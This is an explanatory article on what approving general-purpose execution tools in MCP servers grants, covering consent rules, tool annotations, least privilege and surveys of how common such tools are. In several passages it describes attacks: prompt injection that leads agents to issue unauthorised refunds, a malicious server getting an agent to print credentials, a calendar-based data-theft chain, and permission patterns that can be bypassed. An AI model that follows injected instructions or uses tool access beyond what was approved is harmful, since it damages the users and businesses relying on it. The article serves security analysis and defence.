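# General-purpose execution tools in MCP servers and what approving them grants

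## What does a user approve when an agent asks to use a tool?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on the model's output, such as by looking up a record, editing a file or sending a message. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for building that connection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. A business that runs a database or a ticketing system can use MCP to offer functions, called "tools", to any agent whose application supports the protocol.

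A narrow tool performs one described operation and takes only the values that operation needs, such as an order number. A generic execution tool takes a program or an open-ended instruction as its argument, such as any query in SQL (the usual language for reading and changing databases), any shell command, any file path or any web request. The protocol's designers want a person to be able to refuse a call to either kind of tool before it runs. A user may therefore see much the same prompt for both, although approving a call to a generic execution tool can permit far more.

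### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application that runs the model and that the user sees, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and may run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host connects to each server through a separate client, which it creates and runs internally.

The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol assigns nearly all the supervisory work to the host. The host decides which connections to permit, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. It also keeps the conversation and passes each server only the context it needs. The designers gave the host these complicated duties partly because they wanted servers to be very easy to build.

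The host therefore asks the user for permission, but the server carries out the call. The server does so using a backing credential, meaning the database account, cloud identity, access token or operating-system user under which it runs. The standard fields in a tool's definition don't describe what that credential allows. A host can show the user the tool and the proposed call, but the protocol doesn't provide a list of the credential's permissions.

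### One call, from listing to result

A client begins by sending a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. An online shop might define a tool for its order system like this:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_order",
  "description": "Cancel one customer order that has not shipped",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" }
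    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The model learns what the tool is for from the description, which is written in ordinary language. The input schema defines the format of the arguments, here a single piece of text. The last line contains an annotation, an optional hint about the tool's behaviour.

The host passes these definitions to the model along with the conversation. Suppose an employee types that order 4471 is a duplicate and should be removed. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page describes tools as "model-controlled", so the employee need not name a tool or even know that one exists. The model selects `cancel_order` and fills in 4471. Before anything happens outside the host, the host can show the employee the tool's name and the argument and let them allow or refuse the call.

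If the employee allows it, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument. The server carries out the cancellation under its own credential and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The model may then answer or select another tool. A single instruction from the user can lead to a long series of these calls.

The server can also ask the user for further input before it finishes a call. This is called elicitation in MCP, and a developer can use it to have the server request confirmation. Since July 2026, servers have done this by returning an interim result that contains the question. The host puts the question to the user, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached.

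### Four acts of consent

By the time a prompt appears, the user has normally agreed to two things already.

The user's first decision is to install the server, which involves adding it to the host and, in most cases, signing in or supplying a credential. If the server runs on the user's own machine, installing it also means running somebody else's program there. This decision determines whose code runs and which account it uses, and the user makes it before seeing any tool calls.

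Enabling a tool is a separate decision from installation, though a host may combine the two. A tool is enabled when its definition reaches the model. The specification recommends that applications make clear to users which tools are exposed to the model. A server may add or remove tools over time and notify the client when it does, and it may offer different tools to callers with different authorisation. A host that enables everything a server offers will eventually expose tools that did not exist when the user agreed.

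A one-time approval is consent to a single call with the arguments shown. For the employee above, it permits the cancellation of order 4471.

A standing approval lets later calls of the same tool run without asking the user, whatever their arguments. Hosts often present it as an "always allow" button, and they differ in where they store the choice and for how long. Once a user gives `cancel_order` a standing approval, the model can cancel any unshipped order that the server's account can reach. That includes an order it picks by mistake or because a customer's email contained text written to steer it (prompt injection).

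The same dialog commonly offers both one-time and standing approval, so the employee chooses between them while looking at order 4471. The details of that order are what the employee needs for the one-time decision, but they are poor evidence for the standing decision, which concerns orders that haven't come up yet.

### What the specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), in its revision of November 25, 2025, has two passages on consent to tool calls. The firmer one, in the overview, states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". It also states that users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it.

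The tools page of the July 28, 2026 revision is less strict. It says there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny tool calls, and applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. It doesn't mandate how users interact with tools, so the host can design the interface.

The firm passage and the soft one are best read as parts of a single specification, not as a retreat between revisions. The Model Context Protocol draft overview for the new revision still contained the older sentence in June 2026, as did the mid-July draft, two weeks before release. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dozens of changes, including the removal of sessions, but none to the consent wording. The draft overview did drop a neighbouring principle that required user approval when a server requested use of the host's model, but the maintainers were retiring that feature anyway.

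They are also closer in force than they look. The specification follows an internet standards convention in which words like MUST and SHOULD carry their formal meaning only in capital letters. The overview's "must obtain" is in lower case. A few lines later comes a capitalised statement that implementors SHOULD build robust consent and authorisation flows, but SHOULD lets developers do otherwise if they have weighed the consequences and have good reasons. On a strict reading, a host that runs tools without asking has ignored strong advice but has not broken a formal requirement.

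Most of the capitalized security requirements on the tools page apply to servers, which MUST validate inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. Clients SHOULD ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them the tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent accidental or malicious leaks of private data.

The wording leaves it unclear whether a standing approval satisfies all of this. "Consent before invoking any tool" could mean once per tool or once per call, and the advice to confirm "sensitive operations" suggests that the maintainers did not expect a prompt every time. The advice to show inputs is harder to reconcile with a standing approval. A host could still display each call as it happens, but the user would no longer be deciding whether to allow it.

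According to the overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is because no standard field in a `tools/call` request records that a person agreed. The request carries the tool's name, its arguments and some metadata about the client's version and capabilities, so a server cannot distinguish a call that someone reviewed carefully from one that a host sent automatically.

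No later revision has replaced this text. The MCP versioning page lists 2026-07-28 as the current version, and the roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated on November 16, moved the target for the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027. The November draft of the tools page has the same human-in-the-loop sentence.

### What annotations tell the host

A host cannot see inside a server, so in the March 2025 revision the maintainers added tool annotations, which let server developers describe how each tool behaves. Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, each either true or false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines them and gives the value a client should assume when one is missing.

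| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation when true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond merely adding things | True | Show a warning when true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure when true |
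| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities, as web search does | True | Treat the output with suspicion when true |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a host should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world.

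All four annotations are hints, and the protocol does not check them. A server can declare a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. Clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule was a compromise, according to the official Model Context Protocol blog. During review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The maintainers kept the hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

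According to the same blog post, most clients in practice treat a server as trusted once it is installed. This ties the first act of consent to the third in a way users may not expect. After a person installs a server, the host relies on its annotations and may run a tool marked read-only without asking the user.

The post, written about a year after annotations were introduced, reports that many servers don't include them, that clients vary in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults, and that no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts. Annotations could therefore affect whether a user saw a prompt, but they didn't help the user decide how to respond to it. Developers also attach annotations to a tool as a whole, so a generic execution tool has the same label for every query or command it might run. A Model Context Protocol interest group is discussing whether to let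 annotations change from call to call.

### Least privilege as the yardstick

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is a long-standing test for grants of this kind. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

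To meet this standard, an approval must permit what the current task needs and very little else, and it must lapse when the task ends. The one-time approval of `cancel_order` for order 4471 comes close, because it covers one order, once, and the employee can tell from the argument what will happen. A standing approval of the same tool permits far more than the one cancellation the task required.

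A user may reasonably want to grant something between "allow" and "always allow." An employee clearing two hundred duplicate orders, for example, will not want two hundred prompts. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would get permission for only those orders and only that afternoon, but the user cannot grant this with only those two options.

Even a perfectly fitted approval would solve only part of the problem, because Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns the privileges a program holds. A prompt in the host controls which of the model's calls reach the server, but it doesn't reduce the permissions of the server's own account. If the shop's server connects with an account that can also change prices and read customers' addresses, it keeps those permissions even when the employee refuses every call, and a bug or malicious update in the server could use them without any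 call from the model.

Under complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, a system should check every access to every object for authority, and its designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A standing approval is such a remembered result, from a check in which one person looked at one set of arguments. How much the approval covers depends on the tool's authority, meaning all the effects it can produce with any arguments it accepts, given the account it runs under. For `cancel_order`, that authority is limited to cancelling unshipped orders, because the tool has no argument the model could use to request anything else.

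## Why does approving one general tool approve almost everything behind it?

Suppose the shop replaces `cancel_order` with `execute_sql`, which runs whatever SQL the model passes in its one argument, `query`. The model can still use it to cancel order 4471. If the server's database account has the permissions, the model can also read every customer's address, change prices or delete the order history. A user who has given `execute_sql` a standing approval won't see a prompt for any of these actions.

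Some notation makes the difference exact. Write e(t, x) for the effect of calling tool t with argument x. A one-time approval grants e(t, x) and nothing else. A standing approval grants the tool's whole authority, A(t), which is the set of effects over every argument the tool accepts:

A(t) = { e(t, x) : t accepts x }

The backing credential limits A(t), because a database rejects any query the account lacks permission to run. The same tool therefore has more authority under an administrator's account than under a restricted one. If the task needs only the effects in a set N, the excess is A(t) minus N, the effects that the approval permits but the task doesn't need. Least privilege requires keeping this excess as small as possible.

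A developer who writes a narrow tool settles most of A(t) in advance, because the operation is already in the server's code and the model can only choose which order it applies to. A generic execution tool takes the operation itself as its argument, so A(t) includes everything that the argument's language can express and the account allows. The specification requires servers to validate inputs, but validation does little to reduce A(t). For example, the schema for `execute_sql` accepts any string, including a command that empties a table.

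### Twenty permissions for a task that needs two

Suppose the shop's database has five tables, and the server's account can read, insert, update and delete rows in each. That makes twenty pairs of table and operation. To read orders and flag one for a refund, a support agent needs two of those pairs, reading and updating the orders table.

| Table | Read | Insert | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
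| Orders | Needed | Excess | Needed | Excess |
| Customers | Excess | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| Payments | Excess | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| Products | Excess | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| Staff | Excess | Excess | Excess | Excess |

A standing approval of `execute_sql` covers all twenty pairs, eighteen more than the job requires. If the developer instead offers two narrow tools, `get_order(order_id)` and `flag_order(order_id, reason)`, standing approvals of both cover only the two pairs the agent needs, even if the server still connects with the full-rights account. The server's code could use the account's other permissions, but the model can't reach them through the tools' arguments unless that code has a bug.

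The count is crude, and it misses some of the unneeded access that the narrow tools grant. For example, it ignores rows. An agent handling one complaint needs one order, but `get_order` accepts any order number. If the shop has 10,000 orders, standing approvals of the two narrow tools let the model read and flag the 9,999 unrelated to the complaint, though only one order per call. A single SQL query can cover them all.

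The other omissions make `execute_sql` look better than it is. Permission to update the orders table normally includes every column, so the model could change a delivery address or a total, while `flag_order` writes only the flag and the reason. An account with full rights can also change the schema (the structure of the database), so it can delete a whole table. Databases can also store functions, small programs that a query can call. A query that begins with `SELECT`, the SQL word for reading, may call a function that changes data, so even the "read" column of the table can include writing.

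The count also doesn't measure how likely harm is. A capable model asked to flag a refund will normally write a query that does only that, leaving the eighteen extra pairs unused. They matter when the model makes a mistake or follows instructions planted by an attacker. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes a customer-service bot that needs only to read a company's customer records but has full rights over them. An attacker uses a crafted prompt to make it issue unauthorised refunds.

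### Four families of generic tool

General-purpose execution tools fall into four broad families, based on whether they take SQL, a shell command, a file path or a web request as their argument. A tool in one family can often do what a tool in another does.

A SQL tool can reach the databases its account can open and, with enough permissions, the machine the database runs on. In PostgreSQL, for example, one form of the `COPY` command starts a program on that machine and exchanges data with it. Only administrators and accounts with a particular role can use this form, but a SQL tool that connects through such an account can also run shell commands.

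A shell tool can run, read or change anything that its operating-system user can. That includes most of what the other families offer, since a shell command can open a file, start a database client or send a web request. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limiting the agent to a separate web-fetching tool doesn't prevent network access. If the shell tool remains available, the agent can still reach any address with a program such as `curl`. Even a search command such as `find`, which locates files, has options that delete them or run another program.

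A filesystem-wide tool accepts any path that its user account can open. Shen and colleagues give the example of a tool that can read and write an entire home directory when it needs only one project folder. Home directories often contain private keys and saved access tokens, so read access alone may be enough to get into another account.

Writing files can lead to running programs, because many programs take instructions from files. Git, which tracks changes to code, runs scripts from a project's `.git` folder at events such as a commit. Rust's build tools compile and run a file named `build.rs`. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an agent that makes most file edits without asking but needs explicit approval to change `build.rs`, anything in `.git`, or the code editor's settings files. An agent that can write to such files may not need a shell tool to run code, if somebody later builds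 the project or commits a change.

A tool that sends arbitrary HTTP requests can reach any address that the server's machine can reach, which may include internal systems closed to the public internet. A request can fetch data, change something on the receiving system, or carry private information out in its URL or body. It can also run programs if it goes to a service that starts them on request, such as a software build service or a container manager. Some databases accept queries over HTTP too.

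Some tools wrap a cloud provider's whole command line, so they span several families. Such a tool can run `aws s3 ls`, which lists storage in Amazon's cloud. It can also run other `aws` commands that query databases, copy files, run scripts on virtual machines, and delete the databases, files or machines, across every service the cloud identity may use. Some commands create access keys or change permissions, so an identity allowed to run them can give itself more access.

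The credential therefore limits what a tool can do directly, but the tool may expose another credential. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, a malicious server gets an agent to print its environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts), which include a cloud access key and a database address. An agent with a shell or HTTP tool could then act under an account that nobody considered when approving its tools.

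Tools can also extend one another. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the union of all its tools' capabilities, and even that union can understate what the attacker can do. For example, a tool named `run_tests` that takes no arguments and starts a project's own tests is very narrow by itself. But if the agent also has a tool that can rewrite any file in the project, it can put any program into the tests and run them.

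The developer Simon Willison calls three capabilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Model Context Protocol blog cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a local code execution tool. The maintainers call the code execution tool the linchpin of the attack. A shell tool with network access can supply all three capabilities on its own, because it can read local files, download a web page and upload data.

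Security guidance recommends narrower tools for similar reasons. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) advises developers to avoid open-ended extensions where possible, such as those that run a shell command or fetch a URL, and to use more granular ones. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications ranks excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Google advises app developers in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* to prefer a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that executes any shell command.

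### Approvals that cover some arguments but not all

A host can let the user approve a set of arguments P, rather than just one argument or all of them. The user then grants only the effects e(t, x) of calling tool t with an argument x in P. Several hosts do this for their built-in tools.

VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that the editor's agent uses one tool for every terminal command, so VS Code evaluates each command separately to avoid giving that tool unrestricted approval. In sessions that use its Copilot agent, the user can approve an exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`. The user can also approve web requests to one host, or access to one file or folder. The editor's approval manager is coarser for tools from MCP servers, where the user can approve an individual tool or trust everything a server offers.

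Zed, another code editor, also lets users write patterns that allow particular shell commands, file paths or web addresses for its built-in tools, but its permission prompt offers only a tool-level "always" for MCP tools, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*. In Claude Code, rules that allow MCP tools match the tool's name. Users can block MCP calls that have a particular argument value, but only through a command-line option, and they can't use the same kind of rule to allow such calls. Anthropic says this is because one acceptable value wouldn't show that the whole call was safe.

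The difference is probably because the makers of a host know what their own tools' arguments mean. They can split a shell command into parts and compare each part with a rule. An MCP server's schema may describe an argument only as a string, which could be a shell command, a SQL query or a comment on a support ticket, so the host has no general way to decide which strings belong in P. As a result, the same shell command may qualify for a limited approval through the host's own terminal tool but only for an all-or-nothing one through an MCP server.

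One alternative is to remember the exact argument the user approved, which doesn't require understanding it. Snowflake's agent ties an approval to the specific statement it showed the user, and prompts again if the procedure, arguments or target differ. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* includes a proposal to do the same for dangerous tools in GitLab's AI assistant, so that approving `npm install` wouldn't approve other shell commands. Exact matching limits P to a single argument, but a support employee who flags two hundred orders with `execute_sql` gets two hundred prompts, because each query contains a different order number.

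Patterns are more convenient but can allow more than they appear to. The command `devbox run` starts another command inside a development environment, so a Claude Code rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything also allows `devbox run` followed by `rm`, the command for deleting files. A pattern that allows any Git command ending in `main` also allows a Git option that runs a program the caller chooses. Similar-looking commands can have very different effects, and the user is trying to limit those effects.

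### One label for every query

Tool annotations describe the tool as a whole, so a host can't use them to tell a general tool's safe calls from its dangerous ones. No single value of `readOnlyHint` is right for both a query that reads an order and a query that deletes it.

A tool's static annotations have to represent the worst case. *SEP-1862*, a proposed change to the protocol by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a tool named `manage_files`. Because the tool can delete files, its developer must declare it destructive even though some calls only read. By the same reasoning, the annotations for `execute_sql` must declare that it is not read-only, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and may reach the outside world. Clients should assume these same values when a tool has no annotations, so accurate annotations on such a tool give the host no new information.

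A host that follows the worst-case label will ask for confirmation even when the query is harmless. Morrow lists these unnecessary prompts among the drawbacks, along with models becoming less likely to use a tool marked destructive. Frequent prompts also give the user a reason to choose "always allow", which removes the check on dangerous queries too. A developer could avoid the prompts by marking the tool read-only because people mostly use it for reading. The host might then run a deletion without confirmation, unless the database account or some other control prevents writes.

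As a remedy, Morrow proposes a new request, `tools/resolve`. Before calling a tool, the client would send the server the intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with annotations for that call. For example, if the client planned to call `manage_files` with the action "read", the server could mark the call read-only. The proposal gained a sponsor in February 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, 2026, still lists it as a draft.

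The remedy suits `manage_files` because its `action` argument names the operation. For `execute_sql`, the server would have to work out the effect of an arbitrary query before running it. It could easily recognise a command to drop a table, but if a `SELECT` called a stored function, it would have to examine that function too. The client would still have to trust the server's answer. Morrow also notes that a client could skip the request if it wasn't going to prompt the user anyway, for instance because the user had turned off confirmations for that tool. The proposal could therefore spare users some needless prompts, but wouldn't by itself narrow a standing approval.

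Morrow found the same worst-case problem in the permissions attached to access tokens. GitHub's MCP server has tools that can read both public and private repositories. If each tool has one fixed permission requirement, a user who wants only public data must still grant access to private repositories, because another call to the same tool might need it.

Anthropic tries to make annotations accurate by requiring developers to split tools. The review criteria for its connector directory, a catalogue of MCP servers for Claude, rule out a catch-all `api_request` tool that accepts both safe HTTP methods, such as GET, and methods that change data, such as POST and DELETE. Developers must provide separate tools, even if the description explains the difference, because the annotations determine whether Claude asks for permission. Read-only tools can run without confirmation of each call, but Claude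 always asks before running destructive ones.

This rule separates reading from writing, so each tool can be labelled accurately, but it doesn't limit what a tool may read. The criteria still allow a tool to accept free-form paths, query strings and request bodies if its description names the API or links to the documentation. A read-only tool of that kind could fetch anything the credential can read from the service. In the shop, an equivalent split would leave the support agent with a tool that can read all five tables when it needs to read only one.

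The specification itself uses a general-purpose tool as an example. Its tools page describes `execute_sql`, a tool for Google's Spanner database that takes a region and a free-form query string. The example illustrates how a server can ask the client to copy selected arguments into headers, which are short labelled fields outside the body of a web request, so that network equipment can route the request without reading its body. Under the revision of July 28, 2026, a header can also carry the tool's name (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

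In the example, the client copies the region into a header and leaves the query in the body. Network equipment that read only the headers would get the same tool name and region whether the query fetched one order or deleted all of them. The maintainers use the tool to explain headers, not to recommend its design, but they evidently considered a tool that runs any SQL familiar enough to need no comment.

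### Does a one-time approval avoid the problem?

The discussion of excess so far applies to approvals that cover many arguments. A defender of generic tools can fairly object that a one-time approval grants only e(t, x), however large A(t) is. The user sees the query, allows it and still decides whether to allow the next one. On this view, the user may even be better informed than with `flag_order`, because a narrow tool's code is on the server, where the user can't see it.

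The objection is correct about what the approval permits, but the prompt shows the argument x, and the user needs to know the effect e(t, x). For `flag_order`, a developer decided in advance how the argument determines the effect and could test the result before any customer's order could be affected. For `execute_sql`, the model writes a new program during the conversation, possibly after reading text from an attacker, and the user may be the first person to review it.

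Suppose an employee wants to flag order 4471, which belongs to customer 88, and the prompt shows this query:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refund_flag = TRUE WHERE customer_id = 88;
```

If customer 88 has placed only one order, the query does what the employee wants, but if the customer has placed forty, it also flags the other thirty-nine. The prompt is identical in both cases, but the effect depends on the contents of the database as well as on the query. It may also depend on triggers, programs that a database runs automatically when data changes. If the shop has a trigger that pays a refund whenever somebody sets the flag, approving this query sends out money, even though payment appears nowhere in its text.

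Shell commands can hide even more. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a permission prompt for `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The command looks up what to run in the project's `package.json` file. If the agent has edited that file earlier in the session, the same command may start a different program. A user could approve the edit and the test run separately, find both routine, and still have allowed arbitrary code to run. Saving an approval for only the exact command doesn't prevent this, since the command's text hasn't changed.

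The objection holds for some queries. Anyone who knows basic SQL can see that `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4471` reads the status of one order and, if `orders` is an ordinary table, can approve it about as confidently as a call to `get_order`. So a one-time approval of a generic tool is as narrow as it looks when the user can tell what the argument will do. Whether they can tell depends on the query, the system behind it and the person reading. The support employee in the shop may not know any SQL, and would then be relying on the model's description of what the query does.

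## How common are these tools, and how much are they used?

None of the large surveys of MCP servers counts generic execution tools. Researchers have counted related things, such as servers that let an agent operate a browser, servers whose code starts other programs, and servers that accept shell commands from anyone on the internet. Their results range from about 5% of servers to nearly half, largely because they counted different things.

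### A fifth of servers, half of downloads

Merlin Stein of the UK government's AI Security Institute carried out the largest survey, *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Stein catalogued 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein started with 73,338 candidates from GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard those that weren't MCP servers. The model extracted the tools mainly from each project's introductory documentation, so the catalogue may miss tools that developers didn't document.

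To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the standard sources of JavaScript and Python packages. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period but stayed near 21% of published servers. About 94% of the general-purpose downloads involved tools that can act on their surroundings as well as read from them. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so general-purpose downloads grew far more in number than in share.

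"General-purpose" here doesn't mean the same as "generic execution tool". Stein asked the model whether each server gives access to an open environment, such as the web or a whole computer, or to one specified in advance. The two ideas overlap only in part:

| What the server offers | Label in the survey | Generic execution tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Any shell command | General-purpose | Yes |
| Any file path | General-purpose | Yes |
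| Control of a web browser | General-purpose | Partly: opening any address is open-ended, but clicking one button is not |
| Any SQL query on an internal database | Narrow | Yes |
| Tools with almost no documentation | General-purpose, in an example given to the model | Unknown |

The shop's `execute_sql` would therefore count as narrow, because its server reaches one internal database. Stein also gave every tool on a server the same label, so a harmless tool counts as general-purpose if its server does.

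Six people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled a random sample of 100 servers without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with the model 72% of the time. Because most servers are narrow, a person who marked every server narrow would have agreed more often, about 79% of the time, if the sample resembled the whole catalogue. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.3.

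Most of the growth came from browser automation and "computer use", in which an agent operates a mouse and keyboard or a phone. One of Stein's examples is Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser. Code execution contributed to the earlier rise of action tools only "to a small extent". Stein also sorted tools by function, but the code-execution group includes ordinary file operations as well as command lines, and database queries are in the group for reading data. Because the 50% figure includes a great deal of browser control and leaves out most SQL, it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of downloads that go to generic execution tools.

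### What a download counts

Download counts measure how often machines fetch a package, not how often agents call its tools. One developer may download the same server every day onto a new virtual machine and never use it, while another may install it once and let an agent call it thousands of times. The counts also leave out cached copies, private mirrors, servers that run remotely and typical ready-made connectors in chat applications. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, not which ones they run routinely.

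Downloads also can't show which of a server's tools people use. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers both `read_file` and `execute_command`, an installation counts as one use of each, even if the user has disabled `execute_command`. Stein's finding that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use relies on the same assumption.

Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of downloads on npm, and the top 13 on PyPI account for 42.9%. With kappa at 0.3, a wrong label on one very popular server could noticeably shift the general-purpose share. The survey is good evidence that developers increasingly install servers with wide reach, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent runs a command or query of its own choosing.

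### Privileged code and privileged choice

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 servers from MCP Market, another directory, for operations that reach outside the program. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), and file operations in 613 (24%).

These figures are sometimes alarming for the wrong reason. They show what a server's code can do, but not how much of that the model gets to choose. Suppose the shop's server contains these two functions, each offered as a tool:

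```python
def back_up_orders():
    subprocess.run(["pg_dump", "--table=orders",
                    "--file=orders.sql", "shop"])

def run_command(command):
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

Both tools use `subprocess.run`, Python's usual way to start another program, so a scan for system operations flags both. The first always starts PostgreSQL's backup program with the same settings, so the model can only decide when to run it. The second runs whatever command the model writes, which makes it a generic execution tool.

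Network operations are even less informative. The 56% figure covers both a narrow tool that looks up one order through a web service and a tool that fetches any address the model supplies, because both have to make network requests.

The scan can also miss generic tools. Li and colleagues looked for file, memory, network and system operations, with no separate category for database queries. For a server that passes arbitrary SQL to a database, the scan might record only network use, or nothing at all.

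A bug can let an attacker choose what a server's privileged code does. Li and colleagues describe `blog-publisher`, a server that manages blog posts by running Git commands on the user's machine. Its tools could in principle be narrow, but they report that the server doesn't clean its inputs properly, so an attacker could insert other commands. A user who approves publishing a post may then be approving something much closer to a shell tool, and couldn't tell this from the tool's name.

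Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers make more aggressive use of dangerous operations. They point to 1,837 "API calls" among projects with 0 to 10 stars, which are GitHub's rough equivalent of bookmarks. But the totals for all the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so they almost certainly count servers and not calls. Read that way, the data point in the opposite direction:

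| GitHub stars | Servers | Servers with system operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 834 | 45% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 238 | 47% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 112 | 68% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

This doesn't show that popular servers give the model more freedom, because popular projects are probably larger, and a scanner has more chances to find a match in a larger codebase.

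### What servers list when a client asks

A client can avoid some of this guesswork by starting a server and requesting its tool list. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,360 servers and collected 12,230 tools. They included only servers that a user can download and start with a single standard command.

The researchers looked for tools that can bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, the three capabilities in Willison's "lethal trifecta". A language model read the tools' descriptions, and the analysis marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The researchers then had a real host call these tools and examined the results, with three reviewers settling disagreements by majority vote. They confirmed that 1,062 tools had at least one of the capabilities. Of the 1,360 servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one such tool.

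Many of these tools are narrow. A tool that only lists a user's contacts qualifies because it reads private data. The 27.2% figure therefore includes servers that could supply a step in a data theft, whether or not they let the model write its own instructions.

Zhao and colleagues' census placed 71 servers, or 5.2%, in a category called "Command Execution". A language model assigned each server a single category based on its description and documentation, so a cloud or testing server that also has a shell tool may be counted elsewhere. Some servers in the category may restrict which commands they accept. About one in twenty is a reasonable first guess at the share of servers devoted to running commands, but it leaves out SQL, file and web-request tools.

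The capability labels seem to undercount what shell tools can do. Zhao and colleagues confirmed only two tools with all three capabilities, and they use `execute-command` to illustrate how one tool can serve every stage of an attack. Any unrestricted shell tool with network access has all three, so two looks low for a sample with 71 command-execution servers. The likely reason is that the analysis started from each tool's described purpose, which is often narrower than what the tool can do.

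### Shell tools that anyone can call

In July 2026 an independent researcher, Nicolás Padilla, ran four scans for MCP servers reachable over the internet and confirmed 640 (Padilla, 2026, *Exposed by Design*). Of the 414 servers Padilla tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an application access to an account.

A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller). In the third scan only, Padilla also counted servers that let a caller use tools with no credential at all, and found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Padilla left out of the tests any server that rejected the initial connection for lack of credentials, so the 91.8% probably overstates how rare OAuth is among internet-facing servers generally.

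Across the 640 servers, Padilla found 687 instances of tools that offer shell execution without requiring a credential, identified by names and descriptions such as `run_command` and `bash_execute`. Padilla doesn't report how many servers offer these tools, and one server may offer several. The closest figure is the number of servers rated "critical", which Padilla describes at one point as those with unauthenticated shell execution. These were 17 of 140 servers in the second scan, 41 of 464 in the third and 35 of 296 in the fourth, or 9% to 12%. The paper also uses "critical" for other flaws, such as a case of SQL injection, so these counts only approximate the number of servers with unauthenticated shell execution.

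On a server like this, the approval prompt doesn't protect against outsiders. An attacker can call the shell tool by sending a `tools/call` request from their own program, without having to trick a user's agent into calling it.

The critical servers were less likely to disappear than the rest. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 were gone three days later, but only 9 of the 41 critical ones were. Padilla suggests that they last longer because people rely on them for real work, though the study has no direct evidence of what people use them for.

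The scans exclude servers that run on a user's own machine, which Padilla acknowledges may be the majority. They also covered only a small part of the public servers, since Censys, an internet-scanning company, found more than 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026. The 9% to 12% range therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the share of shell tools among all MCP servers.

### Auditing a server before installing it

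A user or company considering a server needs to know what that particular server can do, regardless of the average. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that looks for risky capabilities in two ways.

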